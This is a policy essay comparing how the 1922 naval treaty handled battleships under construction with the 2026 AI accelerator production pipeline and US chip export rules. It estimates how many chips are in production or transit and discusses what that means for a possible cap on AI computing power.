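Britain stopped first. The Admiralty had ordered its four battlecruisers in October 1921, according to a ministerial answer (Hansard, 1923), and suspended them on about 19 November, a week after Hughes's speech. Critics in the shipbuilding trade thought the suspension could backfire, because the yards would have to rush the ships the next spring if the conference failed. In mid-December Leo Amery, then a junior minister at the Admiralty, still described the ships as "in suspense" and said their future depended on the conference (Hansard, 1921).

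American yards kept building for almost three months. *Scrapping of Warships* (1922), a Poverty Bay Herald cable of 4 February, reports that President Harding had ordered the Navy to stop work on the condemned ships. Navy Secretary Edwin Denby issued the order on 8 February. It covered eight battleships and six battlecruisers, according to *In Anticipation of Naval Treaty Ratification* (2022), a JFK+50 blog post that draws on the New York Tribune. The Navy meant to finish three of the fourteen as warships, presumably West Virginia and the two future carriers. If so, the order temporarily stopped work on West Virginia too, leaving only Colorado under construction.

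Japan stopped work on the battleship Tosa on 5 February, the day before the signing, and formally cancelled her in May, according to The World War II Multimedia Database.

After that, no power seems to have worked on a ship it was going to scrap. The powers destroyed these ships at very different speeds, according to figures Amery gave Parliament in March 1923 (Hansard, 1923).

| Navy | Unfinished ships | Older ships |
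|---|---|---|
| United States | Work stopped on 11 | 2 sold and being broken up, 5 dismantled for sale |
| Japan | Work stopped on 2 | 5 disarmed, 8 paid off (taken out of service) |
| Britain | 4 abandoned, 2 smaller ships ordered instead | 18 made unfit for war, 17 of them sold |

Japan's two unfinished ships were probably Tosa and Kaga. The list leaves out Atago and Takao, whose keels had been laid less than three months before the powers signed the treaty.

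Japan deliberately delayed scrapping its ships. In the autumn of 1922 its navy department announced that it did not feel justified in scrapping any ship until every power had ratified the treaty, and France had not yet made its position clear. Some Japanese politicians wanted a three-power treaty if France and Italy refused. American naval officials also strongly opposed scrapping ships early. A British naval paper, reprinted by the U.S. Naval Institute, complained that Britain had been "over-hasty" in breaking up valuable ships before it was obliged to.

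Britain risked less than this suggests. None of its condemned ships had been in full commission during the conference, and those in reserve cost about £100,000 a year each, as the First Lord of the Admiralty later told Parliament (Hansard, 1926). Scrapping them early saved that money. The Americans risked more, because eleven of their condemned ships were new.

France ratified in July 1923. The Evening Post's *Scrapping to Start* (1923) reports that Denby then called a meeting of naval officials to plan the American scrapping. The five powers deposited their ratifications on 17 August. As the last representative signed, somebody telephoned the Navy Department, and orders to scrap went out at once. *Turning Battleships Into Scrap-Heaps*, a newspaper account of the ceremony, adds that Japan had by then disarmed nine of its old ships.

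The Navy reported that it had met the final deadline eighteen months later. Time's list of ships scrapped and sold includes ten of the eleven unfinished ones. The eleventh, Washington, had already been sunk in the Atlantic.

### What American suppliers were owed

On 1 July 1922, before anyone could be sure that the treaty would take effect, Congress voted $5 million under the heading "Scrapping of naval vessels" (U.S. Congress, 1922). The money paid for looking after the idle hulls of the suspended ships and for storing and listing their materials, including those still in fabrication. It also went towards subcontractors' bills for material they had already completed.

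The word "subcontractors" left out some of the warships' suppliers. Firms that supplied a private shipbuilder were subcontractors, but the Navy was building some of the ships in its own yards, and firms that supplied those yards had contracts with the Navy itself. *War-ships. Subcontractors*, an entry in the Monthly Catalog of American government publications, records that the Navy asked for the word to cover these firms too.

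Another Act of the same day provided for scrapping the ships and let the President cancel or change contracts for their materials. He was to settle claims "upon a fair and equitable basis as he may determine". An executive order, listed in Monthly Catalog's *War-ships. Executive order*, passed these powers to the Secretary of the Navy. The Navy Department would therefore decide what was fair compensation for the contracts it had canceled.

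The Hoopes & Townsend Company, a rivet maker, challenged one of those decisions. In May 1921 it had agreed to supply 186,000 pounds of rivets for $25,110. The Navy postponed deliveries, then cancelled the contract in April 1923, when the company had delivered about a sixth of the order. The Navy awarded it $4,350.34 for its losses but nothing for the profit it would have made. The company declined the award, accepted three-quarters of it as part payment, and took its claim to court.

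In *Burns v. United States* (1928), the U.S. Court of Claims ruled for the plaintiffs. It accepted that the President could cancel the contract, but held that Congress could not reduce what the government owed for cancelling it. Damages for a cancelled contract normally included lost profit, so the court awarded $9,602.63 for that, plus the unpaid quarter of the Navy's award.

Altogether the government paid almost $14,000, more than three times what the Navy had offered and about two-thirds of the price of the undelivered rivets. Most of this was lost profit, because the company had expected to earn 6.25 cents a pound on a price of 13.5 cents.

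The government's lawyers relied on an earlier case in which the Supreme Court had refused lost profits on a contract made under a wartime Act of 1917. The Court reasoned that firms signing under that Act knew the government might cancel. The argument failed because Congress had repealed the relevant law in June 1920, eleven months before the rivet contract. A firm that had signed in 1919 might have received much less for the same cancelled order.

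The court describes the Navy's first postponement of the rivets, on 20 July 1921, as a step taken in anticipation of the 1922 Act, which is odd because Hughes did not make his offer until November. The Navy may have been short of money, or may have been slowing its orders because a conference was coming.

### Was it cheaper to stop?

By November 1924 the Navy Department could put a price on the whole operation. It had spent $154 million on the eleven condemned new ships, which would have cost $462 million to finish, according to Press' *Ships Scrapped* (1924). Their scrap brought in $616,000, or 0.4 per cent of what the Navy had spent on them. Sixteen old battleships brought in $954,000, though their combined tonnage was much smaller. (The tonnage of the new ships included a great deal of steel that nobody had yet put in place.)

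Officials expected the final cost of destroying all the ships, old and new, to reach $25 million, including what the Navy still owed on cancelled contracts. The United States would have had to spend another $308 million to finish the eleven new ships, so destroying them and compensating the contractors cost at most about 8 per cent as much as finishing them.

These figures also cast doubt on the $330 million that the Americans claimed in November 1921 to have spent on their fifteen unfinished ships. If eleven of them had cost $154 million, the other four would have cost $176 million, or $44 million each. But West Virginia had cost about $15 million by then, and each of the two future carriers about $6.7 million. The larger total may have included guns, armour or signed contracts that the 1924 figure left out. The American government also had a reason to prefer a high figure, because it wanted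 credit for its sacrifice.

Britain lost less money because it had started so late. Its four battlecruisers would have cost about £30 million, and the government later said it had saved all but about £2 million of that.

Even that may overstate the loss. By 10 April 1922 the Admiralty had paid £935,218 for the four ships, but all except about £60,000 was for material that the two replacement battleships would need anyway (Hansard, 1922). A month earlier the total had been £533,279, almost all of it for gun mountings (Hansard, 1922). The Admiralty was still negotiating a final settlement with its contractors.

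It is hard to establish what those contractors received for lost work. In December 1922, a minister admitted that the Admiralty had compensated a few warship builders for lost profit and overheads on broken contracts, after checking that the money was legally due (Hansard, 1922). The minister refused to publish the amounts and did not say which ships were involved. So British contractors could, at least in principle, recover lost profit without going to court.

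Japan had fewer contracts to cancel because its navy yards were building two of the unfinished ships, Akagi and Amagi. Private yards at Kobe and Nagasaki were building the other four, and it is unclear how much the government paid those yards.

Workers had a weaker claim than companies. In December 1921 the MP George Barnes asked whether men who lost wages would receive anything if the shipbuilders were compensated, and Amery declined to discuss it. The two replacement battleships eventually provided some work. The Engineer, a British trade journal, expected at least £10 million of their £16 million cost to go on wages over about two and a half years. But it pointed out that the treaty had cut planned British building from about 190,000 tons to 70,000 and removed any prospect of large orders for years. Sheffield's armour and gun makers had already warned that they could not keep up their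 skills without regular practice, a loss that compensation for a broken contract did not cover.

Another MP, William Wedgwood Benn, asked whether the government would compensate builders for two abandoned ships and then sign new contracts for two others. The Speaker ruled that he was straying into propaganda, according to Hansard (1921). The question was reasonable, because although reusing the guns and mountings kept down the cost of changing the order, the government still had to negotiate an end to the old contracts and the terms of new ones.

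### Washington and Tosa as targets

Sinking a ship counted as scrapping it, so a navy could test weapons on a condemned hull before it sank. Washington and Tosa were especially useful for this because they had modern protection, so tests on them could show much more about how a new ship would withstand damage than tests on the old battleships on the scrap lists.

The US Navy tested Washington off the Virginia coast in November 1924 by setting off explosive charges against her hull and dropping heavy shells on her from the air. She stayed afloat until the battleship Texas sank her with gunfire on 25 November. The usual account is that her underwater protection did well, but that officers afterwards wanted thicker decks and a triple bottom on future battleships.

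About 50,000 people watched five tugs tow Tosa out of Nagasaki in August 1922, bound for the naval base at Kure. Tests with explosives and torpedoes began in June 1924. The most important result came from a 16-inch shell fired from 20,000 metres. It hit the water 25 metres short of the ship at an angle of 17 degrees, carried on underwater and went through the hull below the armour.

Gunners would normally count that shot as a miss. The Tides of History (2020), drawing on a naval history by David Evans and Mark Peattie, explains that a shell with a flat head could hit the water as much as 80 metres short and still penetrate, with the best results at about 40. Simple geometry suggests why the shape of the head mattered. If a shell kept going down at 17 degrees, its depth on reaching the ship would be

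$d = x \tan 17^\circ$

where $x$ is the distance by which it fell short. From 25 metres it would be about 7.6 metres down and could still hit the hull. From 80 metres it would be more than 24 metres down, far below the keel of any battleship. The flat-headed shells must therefore have levelled out underwater.

The Japanese navy developed its Type 91 shell from these tests. The shell had a cap for piercing armour in a direct hit and could also travel underwater if it fell short. The underwater ability would probably have mattered for only a few shots, since a shell had to fall within a narrow band in front of the target. Even so, scrapping a battleship had given Japan a better weapon against other battleships. The navy sank Tosa in February 1925, shortly before the treaty's final deadline.

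### Guns without ships

The heavy guns lasted much longer than the hulls. Many guns and mountings were finished or well advanced when work on the ships stopped. The treaty did not include Hughes's proposed ban on parts made in advance, and it let navies keep the guns and mountings.

Britain reused its guns and mountings almost immediately. It had ordered guns, mountings and armour for the four battlecruisers before cancelling the ships, and a minister said in July 1922 that the new battleships could use part of this work (Hansard, 1922). The Engineer reported that November that guns and mountings ordered a year earlier would go into the new ships. The four battlecruisers and the two new battleships were each to carry nine 16-inch guns, so Britain needed 18 guns instead of 36.

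This gave Britain a head start on the part of a battleship that took longest to build. Work on the main armament of Nelson and Rodney had begun more than a year before the yards laid down the ships.

The United States had finished dozens of 16-inch guns for battleships and battlecruisers that it then scrapped. The Navy gave some of the guns to the Army, which mounted them in coastal batteries, including two near the entrance to San Francisco Bay. Japan put twin 16-inch naval turrets into forts on the islands of Tsushima and Iki to guard the strait between Japan and Korea. Accounts disagree about which ships those turrets came from, but they most often name Tosa and Akagi.

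A gun in a fort could not threaten a distant fleet, so these transfers did little harm to the treaty's main purpose. Guns in storage were a greater risk, because a navy that left the treaty could have put them into new ships. In 1938, after the treaty had expired, the US Navy planned to arm its new Iowa-class battleships with the leftover 16-inch guns. It gave up the idea only because the turrets for those guns were too large for the hull its designers had drawn.

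## The path from order to working accelerator in 2026

Accelerators, like the battleships of 1921, contain parts that are slow to make and sit separately for months before assembly. Each accelerator combines processor dies, small rectangles of silicon that carry the circuits, with stacks of fast memory. Different companies make the dies and the memory, often in different countries, and another plant joins them.

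Nvidia, the largest designer of accelerators, has no chip factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes its silicon, three companies supply the memory stacks, and contract manufacturers build the servers. Google also designs accelerators, called TPUs, and gets many of them through the American chip company Broadcom.

Companies rarely publish how long a product spends at each stage, so most of the durations in the table are rough industry figures. The one-month figure for installation comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), which reports how quickly Nvidia's biggest customers put its newest system, Vera Rubin, into production.

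| Stage | Usual time | Who holds the goods | Where | Record or trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitment | Months to years ahead | Nobody yet | Mostly US buyers | Contracts, totals in company filings |
| Wafer processing | 3–4 months | TSMC | Mostly Taiwan | The factory's log for each batch |
| Memory supply | About 6 months, in parallel | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | Suppliers' production and delivery records |
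| Advanced packaging | 1–2 months | TSMC, SPIL, Amkor | Mostly Taiwan | Packaging logs, substrate deliveries |
| Testing | Days to weeks | King Yuan and others | Mostly Taiwan | A test result for each chip |
| Server and rack assembly | 1–2 months | Contract manufacturers | Taiwan, Mexico, US | Serial numbers, customs entries |
| Shipping | Days by air, weeks by sea | Freight companies | In transit | Waybills, customs declarations |
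| Installation | About 1 month | Data-centre operator | Mostly US | Delivery records, visible building work |
| Power-up | Days, if there is electricity | Data-centre operator | Mostly US | Meter readings, heat, network logs |

Memory is produced while the wafers are being processed, so it adds no time to the total. The other physical stages take between six and eleven months to turn a blank wafer into a working accelerator, and nine months is a reasonable middle figure.

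### Orders run far ahead of the chips

Cloud companies order accelerators from Nvidia, and Nvidia separately orders wafers, memory and packaging from its suppliers. Both kinds of order can be placed long before any physical work begins. Amazon's cloud business plans to deploy 2 million more Nvidia processors across 2027 and 2028, according to the investment site INDmoney. The plan includes Rubin Ultra, a successor to the Rubin chips that Nvidia began shipping in volume only in the autumn of 2026. Many of the 2 million processors had therefore probably not been made when Amazon agreed to take them.

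Nvidia publishes what it has promised to buy from its suppliers. The October column below comes from Tom's Hardware and the July column from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. Nvidia's fiscal 2028 runs from late January 2027 to late January 2028.

| Fiscal year in which payment falls due | Commitments on 26 July 2026 | Commitments on 25 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
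| 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

The total had been $119 billion in April, so commitments more than tripled in six months, while Nvidia's quarterly sales rose by 42 per cent. Most of the latest increase came from multi-year memory contracts.

The $203 billion committed for fiscal 2028 is close to Nvidia's expected production costs for that year. The company forecasts revenue growth of about 75 per cent and a gross margin of 72 to 73 per cent, which together imply costs of roughly $200 billion to $208 billion. The comparison is loose because some of the commitments reserve factory capacity or memory for later use, but Nvidia seems to have ordered most of its supplies for the year three months before it began. More than half of those orders were less than three months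 old, which shows how quickly a company could increase its orders if it expected a cap to exempt signed contracts.

Goods in stock are worth much less than goods on order. Nvidia's inventories rose from $21.4 billion in January (Nvidia 2026) to $25.8 billion in April and $31.6 billion on 26 July. The products it sold in the quarter to July had cost $24.1 billion to make, or about $8 billion a month. Its July inventory therefore equalled 3.9 months of sales, which is how long goods spend in stock at that rate.

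That overstates the delay somewhat, because Nvidia was stocking up for the launch of Vera Rubin and its sales were growing. The products it sold in the following quarter cost Nvidia about $29.2 billion, and at that rate the July inventory would last 3.2 months.

Inventory is also an imprecise measure of accelerators in production. It includes graphics cards for games, and raw materials made up $6.65 billion, or about a quarter, of the April total, according to the financial-data site OpenCapital. Wafers still in the factory normally belong to TSMC, which reports one inventory figure for all its customers, including makers of phone chips. Adding the two companies' inventories would therefore count many chips unrelated to AI.

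### Packaging, and how many accelerators come out

Advanced packaging mounts the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring, then attaches that base to a substrate, a small board that connects the package to the rest of the server. TSMC calls its main version of the process CoWoS. VoxBooster's blog *AI Chips Statistics 2026* projects that CoWoS capacity will reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, a second-hand figure it credits to the trade paper Digitimes and TSMC. Wafer capacity does not translate directly into accelerators, because each new generation has tended to use a larger package, and fewer large packages fit on a wafer.

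Nvidia is paying to expand packaging capacity. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports agreements worth nearly $3 billion with Amkor, an American packaging company, and further investment in the billions at SPIL in Taiwan. The substrate maker Kinsus will raise the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. These expansions affect estimates of the pipeline because unfinished work tends to accumulate before the stage with the least capacity. If packaging is short, finished dies pile up waiting for it, and once packaging catches up, the backlog moves to wherever the next shortage is.

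In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia's data-centre sales were $107.6 billion, including networking equipment, and Vera Rubin accounted for nearly $20 billion of its total revenue. The company does not say how many accelerators that represents. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates the number by dividing revenue by an average price. It warns that the results often carry ["significant uncertainty"]. For example, if the true price were 10 per cent lower than assumed, Nvidia would have sold 11 per cent more accelerators than estimated.

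Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had as much computing power as 2 million Nvidia H100s, an older chip that researchers use as a common unit. The number of TPUs shipped rose by about 65 per cent from the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. This growth would therefore have looked much smaller under a cap on the number of chips than under a cap on computing power.

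### How large the pipeline is

The number of items in a stage equals the number passing through each month multiplied by the months each one spends there:

$N = F \times t$

Broadcom's 800,000 TPUs a quarter come to about 267,000 a month. If packaging and testing take two months and the flow is constant, about 530,000 TPUs are in that stage at any time. If shipments grew by another 65 per cent in the next quarter, the number would be closer to 880,000, because the chips already in packaging would have to supply that higher rate.

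For the whole pipeline it is easier to start from the installed stock, meaning all the accelerators already working. Call it $S$, and suppose it grows by a factor $g$ each year. After $T$ years it will be $S g^T$. If no accelerator retires, and each takes exactly $T$ years from the start of production to entering service, everything that will be added in those $T$ years must already be in the pipeline. So the pipeline is

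$P = S g^T - S$, or $P/S = g^T - 1$.

With $g = 3$ and $T = 0.5$, this gives $\sqrt{3} - 1$, or 73 per cent of the installed stock.

Recent growth has been a little slower than that. Epoch AI finds that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An earlier Epoch estimate, summarised in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), was 3.3-fold a year. The table shows the pipeline as a share of installed stock at each rate.

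| Growth per year | 3-month pipeline | 6-month pipeline | 9-month pipeline | 12-month pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 26% | 58% | 99% | 150% |
| 2.6 times | 27% | 61% | 105% | 160% |
| 3 times | 32% | 73% | 128% | 200% |
| 3.3 times | 35% | 82% | 145% | 230% |

If accelerators take nine months to produce and deliver, then at the latest growth rate slightly more computing power is in the pipeline than in service. The American navy was in a similar position in 1921, when its unfinished capital ships would have added 85 per cent to the tonnage of its finished ones. Those ships took years to build, but the ratio for accelerators is similar after only months of production and delivery because the stock is growing so fast.

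The same formula gives the number of accelerators at each stage of the pipeline. If accelerators enter a stage $a$ years before service and leave it $b$ years before service, the number in that stage is $g^a - g^b$ times the installed stock. The stage times below are assumptions chosen to add up to nine months, with growth of 2.6 times a year ($g = 2.6$).

| Stage | Assumed time | Share of installed stock |
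|---|---|---|
| Wafer processing | 4 months | 56% |
| Packaging and testing | 2 months | 22% |
| Server and rack assembly | 1.5 months | 14% |
| Shipping | 0.5 months | 4% |
| Installation and power-up | 1 month | 8% |

More than half of the pipeline consists of wafers not yet cut into dies. Wafer processing takes less than half of the nine months, but the batches at this stage are the newest and therefore the largest. Most of these wafers are in the plants of one company, TSMC, which already tracks every batch. The largest part of the pipeline may therefore also be the easiest to count, if TSMC and Taiwan cooperate.

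The formula assumes steady growth. Total capacity and quarterly sales have been growing at nearly the same rate, as they would under steady growth. But Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is slowing, though it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. A slowdown would make the pipeline smaller than the table suggests.

Retirements would make it larger, because factories would have to replace old accelerators as well as add new ones. Few seem to have been retired so far. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that customers renewing rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper processors, which include the H100, have agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Owners who can charge that much have little reason to retire these processors.

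The growth figures are also based on chips sold, and a chip can be sold well before it is working. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts accelerators that designers have "sold or shipped". Nvidia often sells to a server maker, which still has to build the rack. On the assumed times, such a sale happens three months before the accelerator enters service, and 21 per cent of the computing power sold to date would not be working yet. If Nvidia sold chips only when the finished rack left for the data centre, the figure would be 11 per cent.

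The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that more than 15 million H100-equivalents of computing power had been sold by early January 2026. Growth of 2.6 times a year would have raised this to about 35 million by late November. Between 4 million and 7 million of those would not yet have been in service, even if every building and power line had been ready on time.

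### Delivered accelerators waiting for electricity

Some accelerators sit idle for much longer than a month after delivery. In an interview in late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company had chips in stock that it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. He did not say how many, and no company appears to publish a regular count of delivered accelerators that are still idle.

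Nvidia warned in its annual report that a shortage of data centres, energy or capital could hurt its sales, and described expanding the energy supply as a complex process that takes years. In August 2026 it called land, power and buildings the next critical phase of construction. It also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio where OpenAI will lease space, with about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity. Each generation of equipment there could include about 1.5 million Nvidia processors, but Nvidia does not expect the first data centres to be ready until its fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028.

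Nvidia's largest customers put its newest systems, Vera Rubin, into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. By November, Nvidia (2026) listed racks running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius. These are Nvidia's own claims about its best-prepared customers, which probably had buildings ready. Smaller companies may well wait longer.

Rental prices give owners a strong reason not to leave chips in boxes. Observer reports that the rental rate for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra B300 had risen by more than 60 per cent since its introduction. An operator with idle B300s loses rental income every day and would presumably lease powered space elsewhere if it could find any. Large idle stocks are therefore more likely to come from a shortage of power than from hoarding, at least while no cap is expected.

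Adding an average wait of one month at the end of the pipeline lengthens it from nine months to ten and raises the number of chips in it from 105 to 122 per cent of the working stock. Factory output is unchanged, but fewer chips have entered service.

An outsider could make only a rough estimate of the idle stock, by comparing the electricity that all sold accelerators need with the capacity of finished data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the accelerators' needs at more than 10 gigawatts in early 2026, excluding cooling and other overheads. A 10 per cent error in either number would be larger than the entire installation stage in the table above. Delivery records and electricity meters at each site would be far more reliable, but an inspector would need the operator's permission to see them.

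Installation may also become harder to observe. Nvidia has introduced a design for complete Vera Rubin data centres inside modular containers, which partners assemble and test before delivery. This moves work from the site to a factory and should shorten the last stage. A nearly complete data centre could then sit in a yard, ready to connect.

### Dies, memory and intermediaries

Some parts of the pipeline leave few records outside the companies that hold them. Once a factory has cut up a wafer, it can pack the loose dies into trays and store them for years. Chip companies do this so they can meet a sudden order without waiting for new wafers. The dies take up little space, and an inspector looking at a sealed tray could not easily tell which product they were meant for. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese design company after a die TSMC had made turned up inside an accelerator from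 Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. TSMC had records of making the dies but did not know where they would end up.

Stored memory is also hard to account for, because the same type of stack can go into accelerators from several designers. A memory company's sales records show who bought the stacks, but not when the buyer will use them or in what. Nvidia's long memory contracts could make this worse. If memory arrives faster than it can be packaged, Nvidia will hold a growing stock of parts that are neither accelerators nor ordinary supplies. Like a battleship's guns, these parts would let their owner finish new units faster once it had the other parts.

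Intermediaries make finished accelerators harder to trace. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so counting their accelerators would involve few owners. But smaller AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other enterprises accounted for 44 per cent of Nvidia's latest data-centre sales, or $47.5 billion. Many of them buy through distributors or server makers, and some rent the accelerators to other companies, so the buyer on Nvidia's invoice, the owner and the user can be three separate firms.

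Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* uses analysts' estimates, company accounts, capital spending and studies of large data centres to divide accelerators among owners. This method works best for big public companies. It provides much less information about a private firm holding a few thousand accelerators, or about the stock in a distributor's warehouse.

### What China makes

Chinese production is the most uncertain part of the total. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production data that about 10 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72 per cent in the United States. The Chinese share includes imports and chips made in China, so domestic production must be well below 10 per cent if the estimate is right. Customs records would not correctly show smuggled accelerators, so smuggling could make China's holdings,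 but not its production, larger than estimated.

Legal imports are small by Nvidia's standards. The company shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the quarter to October, about 2 per cent of its data-centre sales, and assumes no sales of data-centre processors there in its forecast for the next quarter.

Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. The site uses Huawei's own Ascend accelerators. This one site is not enough to estimate national production, because Huawei may have sent most of its accelerators elsewhere.

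The main difficulty in estimating output is yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese factory processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with 80 dies, and that an accelerator needs two working dies. The factory could supply 120,000 accelerators a month at a yield of 30 per cent and 240,000 at 60 per cent. Observers who knew the exact number of wafers could still misjudge output by a factor of two. They could determine the yield from the factory's test results, but not from satellite images or customs data. A shortage of suitable memory could also hold the number of finished accelerators below either figure and leave the remaining dies in storage.

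## How US export rules treated chips already made, shipped or ordered

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times, each time while chips were in production, in transit or on order. These rules are the closest precedent for applying a cut-off date to AI chips.

US export rules require a seller to get a licence before sending certain chips to certain buyers. Unlike a chip cap, they do not limit how many accelerators anyone may hold, so a Chinese company could keep every chip that had reached it before a rule began. The seller could also offer a blocked chip to a buyer in another country. If a cap bound all the large buyers at once, the seller might have nobody else to sell to, and its losses could be much larger.

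### Goods on the dock in October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, began the restrictions with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). From 7 October 2022, the day the government released the rule, sellers needed a licence to send advanced accelerators to China, and officials would normally refuse one. The rule includes a savings clause, which lets goods already on their way when a rule takes effect finish the journey under the old rules.

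A shipment could still go without a licence if, on that day, it was in one of four places:

- on a dock for loading
- on a lighter, a barge that carries cargo out to a ship
- aboard the ship or aircraft that would export it
- aboard a carrier on its way to a port of export

The seller then had to export the goods before 7 November. In American export law, goods are normally exported when they leave the country, so the deadline was apparently for departure, not delivery. One sentence gives the deadline as "before" 7 November and the next as before midnight on 7 November, so it is unclear whether a shipment that left during that day met it.

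The clause did not mention orders, so if a Chinese company had paid for a chip in September and it was still in a warehouse on 7 October, the seller needed a licence to ship it, even though an identical chip already on the dock could leave without one. Such a clause protects very little of the computing power on its way into service. Under the stage times and growth assumed earlier for 2026, chips being shipped make up only about 4 per cent of it.

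The rule gave separate relief for chips that went to China only for assembly or testing. A temporary licence let companies based outside China and certain other countries continue this work from 21 October 2022 to 7 April 2023, provided the finished chips went to customers elsewhere.

### A month's notice in 2023 and four months in 2025

The next major rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), covered more chips and more countries. Most of it took effect on 17 November 2023, a month after its release. It also created a temporary licence, valid until the end of 2025, for assembly and testing on behalf of customers elsewhere.

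Nvidia got only a few days' notice instead of a month. The company disclosed that the government had told it on 23 October to apply the new requirement at once to its main data-centre chips, including the A800 and H800, which it had designed for China to stay within the 2022 limits.

The 2023 rule let sellers export gaming chips and some weaker data-centre chips to China without a full licence if they had a written purchase order and notified the government at least 25 days ahead. The government could still refuse, so a purchase order did not protect the sale.

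The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and limited how much computing power many countries could import. This is the closest American rules have come to a cap. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May.

The 2025 rule's savings clause covered goods that were aboard a carrier to a port on 15 May "pursuant to actual orders". The seller had to complete the export by 16 June. Goods waiting on a dock no longer qualified, and the requirement for an order stopped companies from shipping unsold stock abroad to beat the deadline. Neither this clause nor the one from 2022 lists the documents a seller needed. Dated transport papers would presumably have been enough in 2022, and a seller in 2025 would presumably have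 needed a purchase order as well.

The four-month delay helped sellers much more than the clause did. Under the stage times assumed earlier, the delay was long enough to package and test any chip whose wafer was finished on 13 January, build it into a server and load it for shipping.

The 2025 clause was never needed. In May, before the compliance date of 15 May, the government announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Any company that had rushed to buy chips before that date had not needed to. The government formally withdrew the rule only in November 2026, as part of a new rule. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the new rule as stating that the old one "has never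 been enforced".

### The H20, a chip made for one market

After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed a chip for China, the H20, that was weak enough to need no licence. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed one, because of the risk that buyers would use it in a Chinese supercomputer. The 2022 rule had allowed the Bureau to impose such a requirement by informing a company directly, without publishing anything. Investors learned of the H20 requirement from Nvidia on 15 April.

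Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that the company had received no grace period to sell its inventory. Nvidia first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. The final charge was $4.5 billion, about a tenth of the quarter's revenue. It was lower than expected because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials.

Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Kress said the charge related to orders the company had received before 9 April. Those orders did not entitle Nvidia or its customers to complete the sales.

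Few buyers outside China wanted a deliberately weakened chip, but Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer elsewhere in the following quarter. That sale let it reverse $180 million, or 4 per cent, of the charge.

The US government began granting licences for the H20 in August 2025 and expected to receive 15 per cent of the revenue. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies there from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October, so US licensing was no longer the main obstacle to sales.

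### The H200 and the warehouses of Hong Kong

The H200 is a stronger chip that Nvidia sold around the world. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could have it, and a rule of January 2026 allowed officials to consider applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
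- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
- Chinese buyers had to follow export compliance procedures.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- The chips faced a 25 per cent tariff on entering the United States, before they went on to China.

The second condition set one country's share in proportion to another's, much as the naval treaty had done with tonnage. But it applied only to new shipments, not to chips each country already had.

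The US government approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Hardly any chips were shipped for months. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). His statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

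H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August, when Beijing started approving imports case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips and that most had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

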